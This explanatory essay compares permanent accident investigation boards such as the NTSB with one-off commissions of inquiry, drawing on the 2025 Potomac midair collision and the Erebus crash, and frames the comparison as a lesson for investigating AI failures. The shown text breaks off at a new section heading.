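# Permanent safety investigation boards and one-off commissions of inquiry: which learns more from accidents, and what that means for AI

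## What permanent boards and one-off commissions are

To find out why a serious accident happened, a government can use a permanent board or a one-off commission. A permanent board is a public body whose staff investigate accidents as their regular work. The best-known example is the US National Transportation Safety Board. A one-off commission is a group that a government appoints to investigate one event or subject and that disbands after it reports. Examples include presidential commissions in the United States, royal commissions in New Zealand and statutory public inquiries in Britain. Governments now face the same choice over failures of artificial intelligence systems, and they can learn from the long record of older industries.

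A permanent board has its staff, budget and legal powers before an accident happens, and its founding law usually sets which events it investigates. A one-off commission begins when a minister, a president or a legislature decides to create it, picks its members and writes its terms of reference, which set what it may examine. *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2010) quotes Britain's Inquiries Act 2005, under which a minister "may" set up an inquiry, but does not have to, where events have caused or could cause public concern. The same freedom lets commissions cover very different subjects. Te Ara, New Zealand's government encyclopedia, lists commissions on workers' compensation, contraception, the government of Auckland and the 1979 air crash on Mount Erebus.

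Some bodies fall between the two. *Flying is the safest way to travel* (Stoop and Kahan, 2005) describes a Dutch railway accident committee that had permanent members from 1925. They were supposed to meet whenever an accident was serious enough, but they never did. After a run of serious accidents in the early 1950s, the Dutch Parliament replaced the committee with a permanent, independent railway board.

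### Other proceedings after the same accident

Suppose a train derails and passengers die. The police investigate whether anyone committed a crime. The families' lawyers sue the railway for damages. Members of a legislative committee question the transport minister at a public hearing, with their own voters in mind. The regulator checks whether the railway broke regulations, and may fine it. The railway conducts its own review, which it may never publish. Any of these processes can produce good evidence about causes, but each mainly serves another purpose, and most end once they have settled who was responsible. The people involved can easily fail to ask whether a different railway is running the same risk.

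Members of the Dutch railway board reasoned, according to Stoop and Kahan, that the company and the government inspectorate already dealt with blame, so a third inquiry was worth having only if it took a different approach. They left driver discipline to others and studied training, signalling, rolling stock and the responsibilities of management. Organisational causes are those that lie in management, incentives, regulation or culture, rather than in a broken part or one person's mistake. Much of the argument over boards and commissions is about which is better at finding organisational causes and more willing to name them.

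### Why safety investigators leave blame alone

A safety investigation aims to prevent the next accident and leaves questions of guilt and liability to others. The model text is Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport. According to the amendment table in ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2001), ICAO's Council adopted the first version of the annex in 1951, added a clause on the objective of an investigation in 1975, and only in 1994 adopted a rule separating safety investigations from proceedings over blame. The requirement that every state set up an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulator came later still, and appears as new text in a draft amendment, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2013).

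The central rule, 3.1, makes preventing accidents and incidents the sole objective of an investigation. It continues: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability."

The main reason is that investigators need pilots, mechanics and managers to talk, and people talk less if a prosecutor will read the transcript. *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records* (Desjardin, 2020) explains that, under the annex, a state may not release cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, medical information or the investigators' draft analysis for any purpose other than the investigation, unless a designated authority decides that disclosure outweighs the likely harm to this investigation and future ones. The protection is therefore far from absolute, and the authority that can lift it may be a court. Records that the law shields in this way are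 called protected evidence.

Stoop and Kahan add two historical reasons. In the 1940s, airlines and manufacturers were flying new and unreliable technology, and they wanted findings faster than a court could provide them. An aircraft might also be built in one country, registered in another and crash in a third, at a time when British and American manufacturers were competing fiercely. These countries could agree more easily to share a technical inquiry than a trial.

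The same reasoning supports independence from the regulator, whose own rules and approvals may be among the causes. But an authority outside the rule-making system cannot make rules, so its main product is the safety recommendation. These recommendations are published proposals addressed to named bodies, which usually have no duty to carry them out.

Separating cause from blame is harder in practice than in principle. A finding that a captain misread an instrument will sound like blame to the captain, even if the report's preface disclaims it. British marine law allows for this in the regulation headed *Objective of a safety investigation*, which rules out apportioning blame "except so far as is necessary" to prevent accidents. The separation also means that bereaved families must look elsewhere for someone to hold to account, which is one reason they ask for public inquiries.

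Many states have not put the model into effect. Desjardin gives audit figures for October 2020 showing worldwide implementation of about 42 per cent for separating safety and judicial investigations while ensuring they cooperate, and about 49 per cent for laws keeping cockpit recordings from other uses. New authorities are not always very far removed from government. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Hong Kong created an authority to take over investigations from its director general of civil aviation, but placed it under the government's transport bureau. In March 2026 ICAO announced a further amendment, after states had ended some investigations early or handed them to other organisations, so that final reports came late or never. The amendment gives investigators access to all evidence without delay and suggests that a state with a conflict of interest delegate the investigation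 or invite outside observers. It applies from November 2028.

Accident investigation may have made flying safer, but this is less certain than people in the field tend to assume. Stoop and Kahan, who plainly admire the system, calculate that aviation became about 200 times safer between 1945 and 2004, relative to the amount of flying. But they call it an open debate whether accident investigation was a main contributor. Engines, radar and training also improved over those years.

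### Four steps of learning

Learning from an accident takes more than a good report. Someone outside the organisation has to find out that it happened, and investigators have to work out why. The people with the power to change things then have to adopt the recommendations, and their successors have to remember, years later, why the change was made. An invented example shows how each step can go wrong.

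A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, the clamp that grips a ski gondola cabin to its cable might slip, letting the cabin slide four metres before the clamp grips again. If a mechanic tightens a spring and writes "adjusted" in the log, but no authority hears of it, the first step in learning from the near miss, reporting it, has failed.

The next winter a clamp slips again and a cabin falls. This time investigators look into it and correctly identify a worn spring as the cause, and the resort replaces every spring of that age. But they don't ask why such an old spring was still in service, so they don't learn that the manufacturer had doubled the time between inspections to win the contract, or that eleven other resorts follow the same schedule.

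Adoption can also fail. Suppose a better team does find the schedule and recommends halving it. The regulator accepts the recommendation in principle and opens a consultation. Two resorts comply, and the others wait for a binding rule that never comes.

Or the rule is adopted, and no cabin falls for fifteen years. The officials who dealt with the accident retire. A new manufacturer asks for longer intervals, citing the excellent safety record of modern clamps, and a junior official who has never seen the report approves the request.

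Aviation has a partial answer to the first failure. Annex 13 has a category that covers the sliding cabin, the "serious incident", which according to a note in the 2001 ICAO text differs from an accident "only in the result". Other industries often have no reliable way of hearing about such events. *Recommendations for Establishing Process Safety Investigation Boards*, published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE/CCPS), advises any new board to work out how it will learn of incidents and to set criteria for choosing which ones to investigate. A duty to report incidents helps only with learning of them, and someone still has to decide whether to investigate.

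### The case for each form

Supporters of boards and of commissions make plausible claims that the evidence may or may not support. This section lists these claims as hypotheses, each with the kind of evidence that would count against it.

| Claim | Why it might hold | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Boards are faster | Staff, money and legal powers are in place beforehand | Board reports that take years, or commissions that finish sooner |
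| Boards accumulate skill | The same people work on many accidents | A board that misreads an unfamiliar technology or loses its experienced staff |
| Boards compare cases | Old files let investigators recognise a recurring fault | A disaster that the board's own files foreshadowed |
| Boards follow up | The board still exists when the reply arrives | Recommendations that stay open indefinitely |
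| Commissions have stature | Prominent members and public attention make a report hard to ignore | A celebrated report that the government shelves |
| Commissions are free of the existing system | Members need no continuing relationship with the industry or its regulator | Members with close ties to the body under investigation |
| Commissions have wide scope | Terms of reference can take in ministries, budgets and laws | Terms that steer around the government that wrote them |
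| Commissions bring the right expertise | The appointer can choose specialists for this event | Members who spend months learning the field |

The claim about speed can be checked against the deadlines in Annex 13. Under the current edition, as summarised in IATA and IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), an authority should publish the established facts within thirty days if an accident attracts heightened public attention. The final report should follow within twelve months if possible. If it doesn't, the state must issue a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. The final report must also cover deeper systemic causes, so a board cannot properly meet the deadline by identifying only the part that failed.

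The main scholarly comparison of the two forms came out of a Duke University project. Its team of faculty and students observed that disasters almost always lead to one-off inquiries, and asked whether governments should use permanent bodies more. According to Bass Connections' *Regulatory Disaster Scene Investigation*, the team interviewed officials at the transport board and at the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, and then asked financial, energy and environmental agencies whether such a body could work in their fields. The project contributed to a chapter by Balleisen, Bennear, Cheang and colleagues (2017), *Institutional Mechanisms for Investigating the Regulatory Implications of a Major Crisis*, which compares the commission of inquiry with the safety board. The chapter appeared in *Policy Shock*, a book about regulation after oil spills, nuclear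 accidents and financial crises.

The evidence for that comparison is uneven. The references in the book's *Conclusions* list interviews with seven people at the transport board, including its chairman, while the material on commissions consists of published studies and official documents. People who work at a board know it well, but they also have reason to judge it favorably.

Bennear, who co-wrote the chapter, had presented the project's questions at a Paris conference three years earlier, in *Role of Independent Investigatory Agencies in Crises* (2014). She asked why the transport board had succeeded and the chemical board had faltered, although both are independent agencies. She concluded that independence is "necessary, but not sufficient". Relations with industry and regulators also mattered, as did leadership, and she quoted a congressional complaint that the chemical board's chairman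 had driven away all its experienced investigators. Two boards make a small sample, and the complaint came from the chairman's political critics. Still, the contrast suggests that making a board permanent is not enough, because a board whose investigators leave loses the accumulated skill that was supposed to justify its permanence.

The relations with industry she describes are also in tension with independence. The transport board relies on a party system, in which manufacturers, operators and unions supply technical staff to an investigation that the board leads. This gives the board knowledge it could not afford to keep on its payroll. It also includes the companies with the most to lose in the investigation, and a commission may be freer to work without them.

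In *Recalibrating risk*, the closing chapter of the Duke book, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) point out that some crises produce no significant change in regulation, and suggest Hurricane Katrina and American mass shootings as possible examples. Most of the cases they chose for the book did lead to some change, so it is more useful for understanding how reform happens than for estimating how often it does.

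### When politicians appoint a commission

People can learn from a commission only if someone appoints one. Sulitzeanu-Kenan studied the decision to appoint one in Britain, using newspaper coverage from 1984 to 2003. He identified 620 public issues that had not led to an inquiry and compared a random sample of them with issues that had. Coders judged how close to central government the blame fell, with private companies and local authorities at the remote end of the scale. He also measured press attention and the government's popularity.

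The decision to appoint an inquiry depended strongly on short-term blame avoidance, how prominent the issue was in the media and how popular the government was at the time. The study covers only one country and ends before the Inquiries Act 2005, but that Act left the choice with ministers, so the incentive to avoid blame remains.

Later research also complicates the claim about stature. *Blame Avoidance and Crisis Inquiries* (2020), a survey of it, reports that an inquiry's formal attributes give it legitimacy while it is at work, but that once the report is out, people judge the report itself and those attributes count for almost nothing. Stature may therefore help a commission more in gaining public trust at the start than in getting its recommendations adopted.

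The two forms are also hard to compare fairly because their cases are selected differently. Boards investigate many accidents that few people outside the industry hear about, while commissions investigate events that politicians found it useful or unavoidable to have examined. Counting famous reforms would favor commissions, and counting reports delivered on schedule would probably favor boards. Events that both investigated are a better test, but there are few of them.

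## The National Transportation Safety Board and the 2025 Potomac collision

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The board's handling of that accident is a useful test of the claims made for permanent boards. Its investigators worked quickly and looked for causes well beyond the pilots' actions, but they found that people had been reporting the danger for years.

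### How accident investigation left the regulator

The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* traces its work to the Air Commerce Act of 1926, under which the Department of Commerce investigated aircraft accidents. The department also licensed pilots and ran the radio beacons that guided them, so it had a conflict of interest. This became hard to ignore in May 1935, when Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico died in an airliner crash in Missouri. Commerce officials mostly blamed the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the department. Congress created a separate Air Safety Board in 1938, but it lasted only two years. In 1940 the work passed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote safety rules.

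In 1967 Congress gathered the federal transport agencies into a new Department of Transportation and set up the NTSB inside it, believing that one organisation with a clear mission would do more for safety than a separate investigator for each kind of transport. In 1974 Congress moved the board out of the department, reasoning that no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other, because an accident might expose failings in the department's own regulation.

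The board has five seats. The president nominates each member for a five-year term, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. A few hundred investigators, engineers and support staff work under them. The board has lent staff to other inquiries, including the one into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

### From the first phone call to the vote

An airline must notify the board of an accident immediately, and the board keeps an operations center open day and night to take the call. No politician has to decide whether to hold an inquiry, so the short-term blame avoidance that Sulitzeanu-Kenan found in British appointments has little influence on whether an accident is investigated. The board has some discretion outside aviation. It chooses which road crashes to investigate, for example, and has used that discretion to examine cars with automated driving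 systems.

After a major accident, the board sends a "go team" of specialists who take turns being on call and can leave within hours. An investigator-in-charge runs the investigation, and a board member often travels with the team to speak to the press.

The team's first job is to secure the evidence. The board can subpoena witnesses and documents, and its investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies unless the attorney general concludes that the event may have been a crime. Technicians take the flight recorders to the board's laboratory in Washington, where they extracted data from 529 recorders and other devices in 2025. US law forbids the board from releasing cockpit recorder audio, but it may publish a transcript of the relevant parts.

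The investigator-in-charge then divides the work into groups by subject. Francis (2026) reported for the pilots' union, in *Preventing the Next Tragedy*, that the Potomac investigation had 13 groups, covering subjects such as air traffic control, aircraft systems and human performance. Each group establishes facts and leaves interpretation for later. The board puts the evidence in a public docket, which ran to more than 19,000 pages for the Potomac collision. It may also hold a hearing where witnesses testify under oath. The Potomac hearing took 33 hours between 30 July and 1 August 2025.

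The board's staff write the analysis and a draft report. The members debate the draft in public, can change it, and vote on the findings, the recommendations and the probable cause, which is the formal statement of what caused the accident. KTVZ, an Oregon broadcaster, reported that investigators had proposed 48 recommendations on the Potomac collision, and the members adopted 50.

In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the NTSB says it has no authority to regulate transport or start enforcement action. The secretary of transportation must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department, but may reject them. Board staff grade each response and keep the recommendation open until the recipient acts or staff no longer expect it to.

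### The party system

Under the party system, organisations involved in an accident supply technical staff to the subject groups, which board employees lead. The parties to the Potomac investigation included the flight attendants' and machinists' unions, the local airports authority and Collins Aerospace, an avionics company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, has a legal right to take part in aviation investigations, but not in determining the probable cause.

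Besides bringing in expertise, the arrangement lets companies learn early about faults in their own products, so they can fix them before the report comes out. The board counts such changes, made without a formal recommendation, as "safety actions". It recorded 356 in 2025, though it doesn't claim to have caused all of them.

However, the companies have their own reasons to take part. A manufacturer that helps examine a failed part may soon be defending itself in court over that part, and its engineers will have seen the evidence before the families' lawyers do. *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a study the board requested from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, made this criticism and described the conflict of interest as inherent in the system. It did not propose abolishing the system, but advised the board to draw more on outside experts from universities, NASA and other government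 laboratories.

Defenders of the system point out that parties may not send lawyers or insurers, that staff write the analysis without the parties, and that no part of the board's report may be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. They add that the parties have opposed interests, so if a manufacturer steers a group toward pilot error, the pilots' union can object. This is a reasonable defense when the parties disagree, but it offers less protection against a mistake that suits all of them. Because claimants' representatives are also excluded, no one in the groups speaks for the passengers.

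The FAA took part in the Potomac investigation and was the organisation with the most to lose from it. The board members still listed its failures first in the probable cause. RAND's worry therefore looks weaker here than it might in a dispute over a single component, where one manufacturer may be the only source of expertise.

### Two minutes over the river

Reagan National Airport lies beside the Potomac. At the time of the accident, a helicopter corridor called Route 4 followed the river's east bank, with a ceiling of 200 feet. Airplanes landing on runway 33 descended across it.

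*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the board chairwoman's testimony to Congress, describes the events leading up to the collision. One controller was handling both the airplanes and the helicopters. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew that a regional jet was circling to land on runway 33. Because of poor reception, they did not hear the word "circling". The instructor pilot replied that he had the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, which would make the helicopter crew responsible for seeing the jet and staying clear of it. The controller approved. The two aircraft were then about 6.5 nautical miles apart in the dark. The jet was one of five airplanes approaching from the south, and investigators later concluded that the crew had been looking at a different one.

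About 20 seconds before impact, after an automatic alert had sounded in the tower, the controller asked again whether the helicopter crew could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The instructor again said he had the traffic in sight. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, well above the ceiling of the helicopter route.

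NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its statement of cause with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a landing path, its failure to review the route, and its failure to act on warnings. The helicopter crew misidentified an airplane and flew too high, and the board also named the crew's failure to keep visual separation as a cause. But even a helicopter flying exactly as the chart allowed, at 200 feet over the shoreline, would have passed only about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal glide path to runway 33.

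Investigators traced the altitude error back in the same way. The Army had not made its pilots aware of how inaccurate these helicopters' altimeters could be while still within tolerance. Helicopters also commonly flew too high. Over 13 months, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on the northern segment of Route 4, where the collision happened, exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

The investigators found a similar drift in the use of visual separation. The tower's operations manager testified that controllers would "just make it work", using every available tool to keep heavy traffic moving. An Army instructor said that he sometimes answered a traffic advisory before he had seen the airplane, if he knew it was far away. Controllers and pilots therefore trusted each other more than they should have. The board's staff called this the normalization of deviance, a term from Diane Vaughan's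 study of the Challenger disaster for the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard. The members listed airline scheduling, the number of arrivals the airport accepted, and the Army's incomplete system for managing safety among the contributing factors. The report shows that a permanent board can look beyond broken parts and pilot error.

The investigation was also fast. On 11 March 2025, 41 days after the collision, the board issued two urgent recommendations asking the FAA to close part of Route 4 whenever runway 33 or its opposite end, runway 15, was in use, and to find helicopters another way through. The FAA had already restricted the airspace after the accident, and three days after the recommendations it removed that part of the route from the charts entirely, which the board classed as exceeding what it had asked for. On 27 January 2026, two days before the twelve months that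 Annex 13 allows ran out, the members approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The full report followed some weeks later.

The board usually takes longer on large cases. It took about 17 months to report on the door plug that came off an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, and about 20 to finish its investigation of the ship that brought down Baltimore's Key Bridge that March. Existing staff and powers clearly helped the board start quickly on the Potomac collision, but the priority given to the case probably also helped it finish quickly.

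### The warnings already on file

After the collision, the board's investigators formed a separate group to find out who had known about close calls near the airport. They found records in at least half a dozen systems. The table gives some of the counts from the final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (NTSB, 2026).

| Record | Period | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport | Who had access |
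|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | Airlines and a data-sharing program |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 | FAA and the program |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 | FAA and the program; the board on request |
| Confidential reports to NASA | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | The public |
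| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 | The Army |
| Radar: under 1 nautical mile apart and under 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 | FAA and the program |
| Radar: under 1,500 feet apart and under 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 | FAA and the program |

Many of the 15,214 encounters were probably legal and routine. The count comes from radar tracks, which don't show whether a pilot had the other aircraft in sight and was properly keeping clear. The 85 closest encounters, about two a month, are better evidence of danger.

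Another common measure missed most of the encounters on the last part of the approach, where helicopters were flying under landing airplanes. It counts how often an airliner's collision-avoidance system orders the pilot to climb or descend when a crash is imminent. The measure missed the encounters because the system suppresses these orders close to the ground, where they could be dangerous. By this measure, the airport looked safer than average, with 13.9 orders per 10,000 flights near Reagan National against 21.7 nationally. Analysts at the FAA-supported data-sharing program had noticed some risk near bridges farther from the runway but could not see it closer in.

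Some people had noticed the danger before the crash, without an investigator's advantage of knowing where to look. In April 2024 an airline pilot reported to the NASA system that a helicopter had been some 300 feet below his airplane, and suggested better separation on the river approach. Another pilot, landing on runway 33, had described a helicopter whose crew confirmed that they could see him and then appeared to turn into his path. A retired FAA specialist who audited the tower as a contractor took his concerns about the helicopter routes to its manager. Local controllers and helicopter operators had also made recommendations about known conflict areas, which the FAA had not acted on.

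The NTSB itself could see little of this. Under a 2012 memorandum, it may ask the data-sharing program only about specific airline accidents, and the program's executive board must approve each request and review anything the NTSB wants to publish. These limits are meant to reassure airlines and pilots that what they share won't be used against them. States protect witness statements for the same reason. But the limits also meant that the country's most experienced investigators could not search the data for a pattern until people had died. Boards therefore recognise recurring faults from their old files mainly in accidents, because another organisation may hold the records of near misses. In one of its 50 recommendations, the NTSB asks the FAA to define close encounters objectively and keep a public database of them.

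### Advice the FAA had turned down

The board's files contained advice relevant to the collision, much of it about Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). An aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcasts its position, and ADS-B In receives these broadcasts and shows the pilot nearby traffic. The FAA has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace since 2020 but has never required ADS-B In.

In February 2008 the board told the FAA that leaving out the receiver was a mistake, and that the receiver would improve safety immediately, especially near airports. In 2012 Congress ordered the FAA to begin writing a rule requiring receivers in crowded airspace. The FAA planned to finish the rule in 2022, but Congress repealed the order in 2018. After two sightseeing airplanes collided in Alaska, the board made a narrower proposal in 2021, covering air tours and small commercial operators. The FAA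 replied in 2023 that its existing requirements were adequate.

The NTSB (2026) later simulated how such a system would have performed over the Potomac. The airline crew would have heard a first warning, with the helicopter's direction and distance, 59 seconds before the collision. They actually noticed the helicopter about one second before.

The FAA also declined to adopt a less famous recommendation. In 2015 controllers' errors contributed to two fatal midair collisions, one near Moncks Corner, South Carolina, and the other in San Diego. The board asked the FAA and three companies that run control towers under contract to use the two accidents as examples in controller training. The companies did so. The FAA said it had given controllers other training, in "threat and error management", and in 2022 it said it did not intend to add the examples. The following year the board closed the recommendation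 and classified the FAA's response as unacceptable. None of the Reagan National controllers whom investigators interviewed after the 2025 collision knew the term "threat and error management".

The episode is a clear case of failure to adopt a lesson after the investigators had done their part, although we cannot say that the lesson from Moncks Corner would have saved the people on the Potomac.

The members listed the FAA's failure to implement earlier recommendations, including ADS-B In, among the factors that contributed to the accident. This was a fair use of the board's institutional memory, which a new commission would have had to reconstruct. But the board was also judging what happened when another agency ignored the board's own advice. An outside panel might have asked whether the board could have argued its case better over those 17 years, which an agency is unlikely to ask itself.

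### The recommendations in Congress

Because the FAA had declined to write the rule, supporters of ADS-B In turned to Congress. The Senate's ROTOR Act took up the longstanding recommendation. House committee leaders introduced a rival bill, the ALERT Act, which they said would address all 50 recommendations.

The board disagreed, and in a letter of 26 February 2026 it told the House committees that it could not support their bill because many of the main provisions, including those on ADS-B In, fell short (NTSB, 2026). The staff also published a comparison of the bill with the recommendations. The committees rewrote the text with technical help from the board, which said a month later that the new version would address its recommendations once the agencies had completed the actions the bill required (*Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board*, 2026).

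The House passed its bill, which left two versions to reconcile. In July the board was urging lawmakers to settle the differences (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). On 17 November 2026 leaders of the transport committees announced an agreement in principle that any aircraft required to carry ADS-B Out must also carry ADS-B In. The rules for military aircraft were still under negotiation, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*. That is a large gap, because the bill was prompted by a collision with an Army helicopter that was flying with its ADS-B Out switched off (Associated Press, in WPXI's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*). On 23 November, almost 22 months after the collision, there was still no law and the flight attendants' union was pressing for a vote (Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, 2026, *For the Families of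 5342 and All of Us Making Aviation Fly*).

Here the board had an advantage over a body that disbands, because its staff could compare each draft bill with the recommendations and tell Congress within weeks where it fell short. A former commissioner can write an open letter but has no staff to check bills. Others also helped keep the issue before Congress. Families of the dead organised the event at the Capitol where senators announced the November agreement, and the pilots' union campaigned beside them.

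### What an 82 per cent acceptance rate means

The board reports that recipients have implemented 82 per cent of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. It counts a response as acceptable if the recipient did what the board asked, did something else that the board considers as good, or did more than it asked. It counts a refusal or a failure to reply as unacceptable.

The rate covers only closed recommendations, so one that an agency has resisted for ten years doesn't lower the rate until the board gives up and closes it. The board itself also decides when to close a recommendation and whether the response was good enough. Every recommendation counts equally, so adding two case studies to a training course has the same weight as fitting new equipment to thousands of aircraft, and recipients presumably accept the cheaper ones more readily.

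In 2025 the board closed 113 recommendations across all forms of transport as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of about 90 per cent. For aviation alone, it closed 17 as acceptable and 8 as unacceptable, a rate of 68 per cent. One year's numbers are too small to show a trend, but they are a reason not to apply the long-run average to any particular industry. An acceptable grade also doesn't show that the change prevented an accident.

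Falling accident rates can't settle that question either, because technology and training improved too. Fatal airline crashes are now so rare in the United States that a single one can change the statistics for years. The Potomac collision was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001. For most of the time between the two accidents, the helicopter route and the runway were both in use and the FAA had not required ADS-B In, so the low number of deaths was a poor guide to the risk at this airport.

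A better test would compare organisations that adopted a recommendation with similar ones that did not. The response to the two 2015 collisions comes close, because three tower companies changed their training and the FAA refused. But the towers differ in size and traffic, and midair collisions are far too rare for their numbers to be compared. Researchers would have to use near misses instead, which the FAA had no standard way to define.

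### Fewer staff and insecure seats

The NTSB had 445 employees in fiscal year 2024 and 416 at the end of September 2025. It attributes the drop to retirements, other departures and a federal hiring freeze, and expected more people to leave in 2026. The president's budget request for 2027 would pay for 445 employees and includes $42 million to move the board's headquarters. The NTSB warned that without that $42 million it would have to cut safety staff significantly.

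Those employees take on more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year and help with about 450 foreign ones. They completed 1,436 reports in 2025, 18 per cent more than the year before, so the loss of staff has not yet reduced the number of reports. Most were about small accidents, and the board members themselves adopted only 18. The strain is easier to see outside aviation. A twenty-page appendix to the NTSB's annual report covers railway, transit and pipeline accidents for which the board did not complete an investigation, including some it was required to investigate. These accidents may never get the search for organisational causes that the Potomac collision received.

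The board's members are also under pressure. The president may legally remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 the White House removed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, who challenged the decision in court. J. Todd Inman, a member who signed the February 2026 letter to Congress, no longer appears in the annual report, which lists four members and an empty seat.

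None of this visibly softened the Potomac findings, in which the members blamed the FAA and the Army, both part of the president's own administration. The 1974 Act protected investigators from the department whose work they examined, but the president who appoints the head of that department also nominates the board. In later cases, if a president can remove members at will, they may have to consider the risk to their own jobs when they vote on a federal agency's failings.

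## Erebus, Gander and Dryden: when permanent investigators fell short

After the Potomac collision, the NTSB's investigators looked well beyond the pilots. Permanent investigators in other countries have sometimes stopped much sooner, or quarrelled among themselves, until a judge or a parliament intervened. Cases from New Zealand, Canada and Australia are the best evidence that experienced full-time staff do not always reach the right diagnosis.

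### The flight path to Mount Erebus

On 28 November 1979, an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing flight over Antarctica flew into the lower slopes of Mount Erebus, killing all 257 people aboard. Two official investigations reached opposite conclusions about the crew.

Ron Chippindale, the chief inspector of air accidents and a permanent official, investigated first. The Ministry of Transport administered his office and also contained the Civil Aviation Division, which regulated the airline. However, Mahon (1981) points out in *Report of the Royal Commission to Inquire into the Crash* that the law declared the inspector's office entirely independent of both. Chippindale used this freedom and found the division at fault in some respects. He finished his report on 31 May 1980, six months after the crash. In his view, the probable cause was the captain's decision to continue at low level toward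 an area where the ground and horizon were hard to make out, when the crew were not certain of their position, and the crew's subsequent failure to notice the ground rising in front of them.

The government had announced a royal commission in March, before Chippindale finished, according to erebus.co.nz's *Hon. Justice Peter Mahon*, a page that strongly favors the commissioner. Its only member, the High Court judge Peter Mahon, reported in April 1981 after four extensions of his deadline. He cleared the crew completely and blamed the airline, whose staff had changed the flight path in the computer about six hours before departure without telling the pilots.

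Woodhouse, Cooke and colleagues (1981), in *Judgments of the Court of Appeal of New Zealand*, explain how the change came about. The airline originally planned to fly over Ross Island, where Erebus stands, at 16,000 feet or higher. In 1978 a member of its navigation staff apparently typed a longitude of 164° 48′ into the computer instead of 166° 48′. The mistake moved the southern end of the route over the flat ice of McMurdo Sound, about 25 miles west of the American base there. Pilots commonly flew down the Sound anyway, often well below the official minimum altitude, because the views and the radio contact were better. Shortly before the fatal flight, the navigation staff noticed a discrepancy, which they said they believed was very small. Their correction put the route back over the volcano.

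Chippindale could therefore describe the change as correcting an error, while Mahon held that it had put the aircraft on a collision course without the crew's knowledge.

Both men concluded that the crew had flown into a whiteout, in which snow-covered ground under uniform cloud looks flat even where it slopes upward. A crew who believed they were over the Sound would have expected to see flat white ground ahead.

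They disagreed about whether the crew believed this, and the cockpit voice recording was of little help because the sound from behind the pilots was very poor. Chippindale thought he could hear the two flight engineers becoming more and more alarmed. Mahon thought that neither engineer had expressed any doubt to the pilots about the aircraft's position. He also rejected a widely reported line from Chippindale's transcript, in which someone remarks to "Bert" that it is a bit thick, because nobody on the flight deck was called Bert.

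Mahon relied heavily on the evidence of the captain's wife and two daughters, who said he had plotted the route at home the night before on an atlas and two maps. Mahon inferred that the captain had a computer printout with him, and any printout from before the change would have shown a route down the Sound. This is good evidence of what the captain expected, although it depends on an inference about a document nobody found.

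Chippindale, the permanent investigator, had already discovered the changed coordinates after returning from Antarctica in December 1979. His report mentioned the change but gave this crucial fact little weight. Mahon complained that the wording did not make clear that the airline had moved the flight path before departure without telling the crew.

Mahon instead heard evidence for 75 days, with lawyers present for the airline, the pilots' union, the regulator, the aircraft's manufacturer and the passengers' estates. The airline's witnesses defended its procedures and blamed the crew. Under cross-examination they had to respond to documents and admit facts that Mahon believed the airline had not shared even with its own lawyers. He also interviewed people in North America and Britain, visited the crash site, and thanked specialists from the NTSB and the British accident inspectorate for their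 help.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Chippindale. Mahon began with Chippindale's report, and he had ten more months and a legal team. Under his terms of reference, he also had to consider whether anyone's act or failure to act had contributed to the crash, which meant considering blame. Safety investigators avoid blame partly so that witnesses will talk, but in the Erebus case hostile questioning about fault produced the better account of the organisation.

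Mahon's choice of a single dominant cause is less convincing. According to NZHistory, the New Zealand government's history website, he listed ten factors and thought the crash would not have happened if any one had been missing. He called the change of route dominant because it was the only factor that operated from take-off to impact, according to *DC10 crash blamed on omissions by airline*, a newspaper report of his findings. A safety investigator does not need to single out one cause. Mahon also thought the disaster would very probably not have happened if the captain had flown to Antarctica before. The airline's own rules required that experience, but it had ignored the requirement for two years, and the regulator never checked. In October 1979 the regulator agreed to the airline's request to drop the requirement. Mahon concluded that the regulator had been too ready to approve whatever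 the airline proposed.

### The "litany of lies" in court

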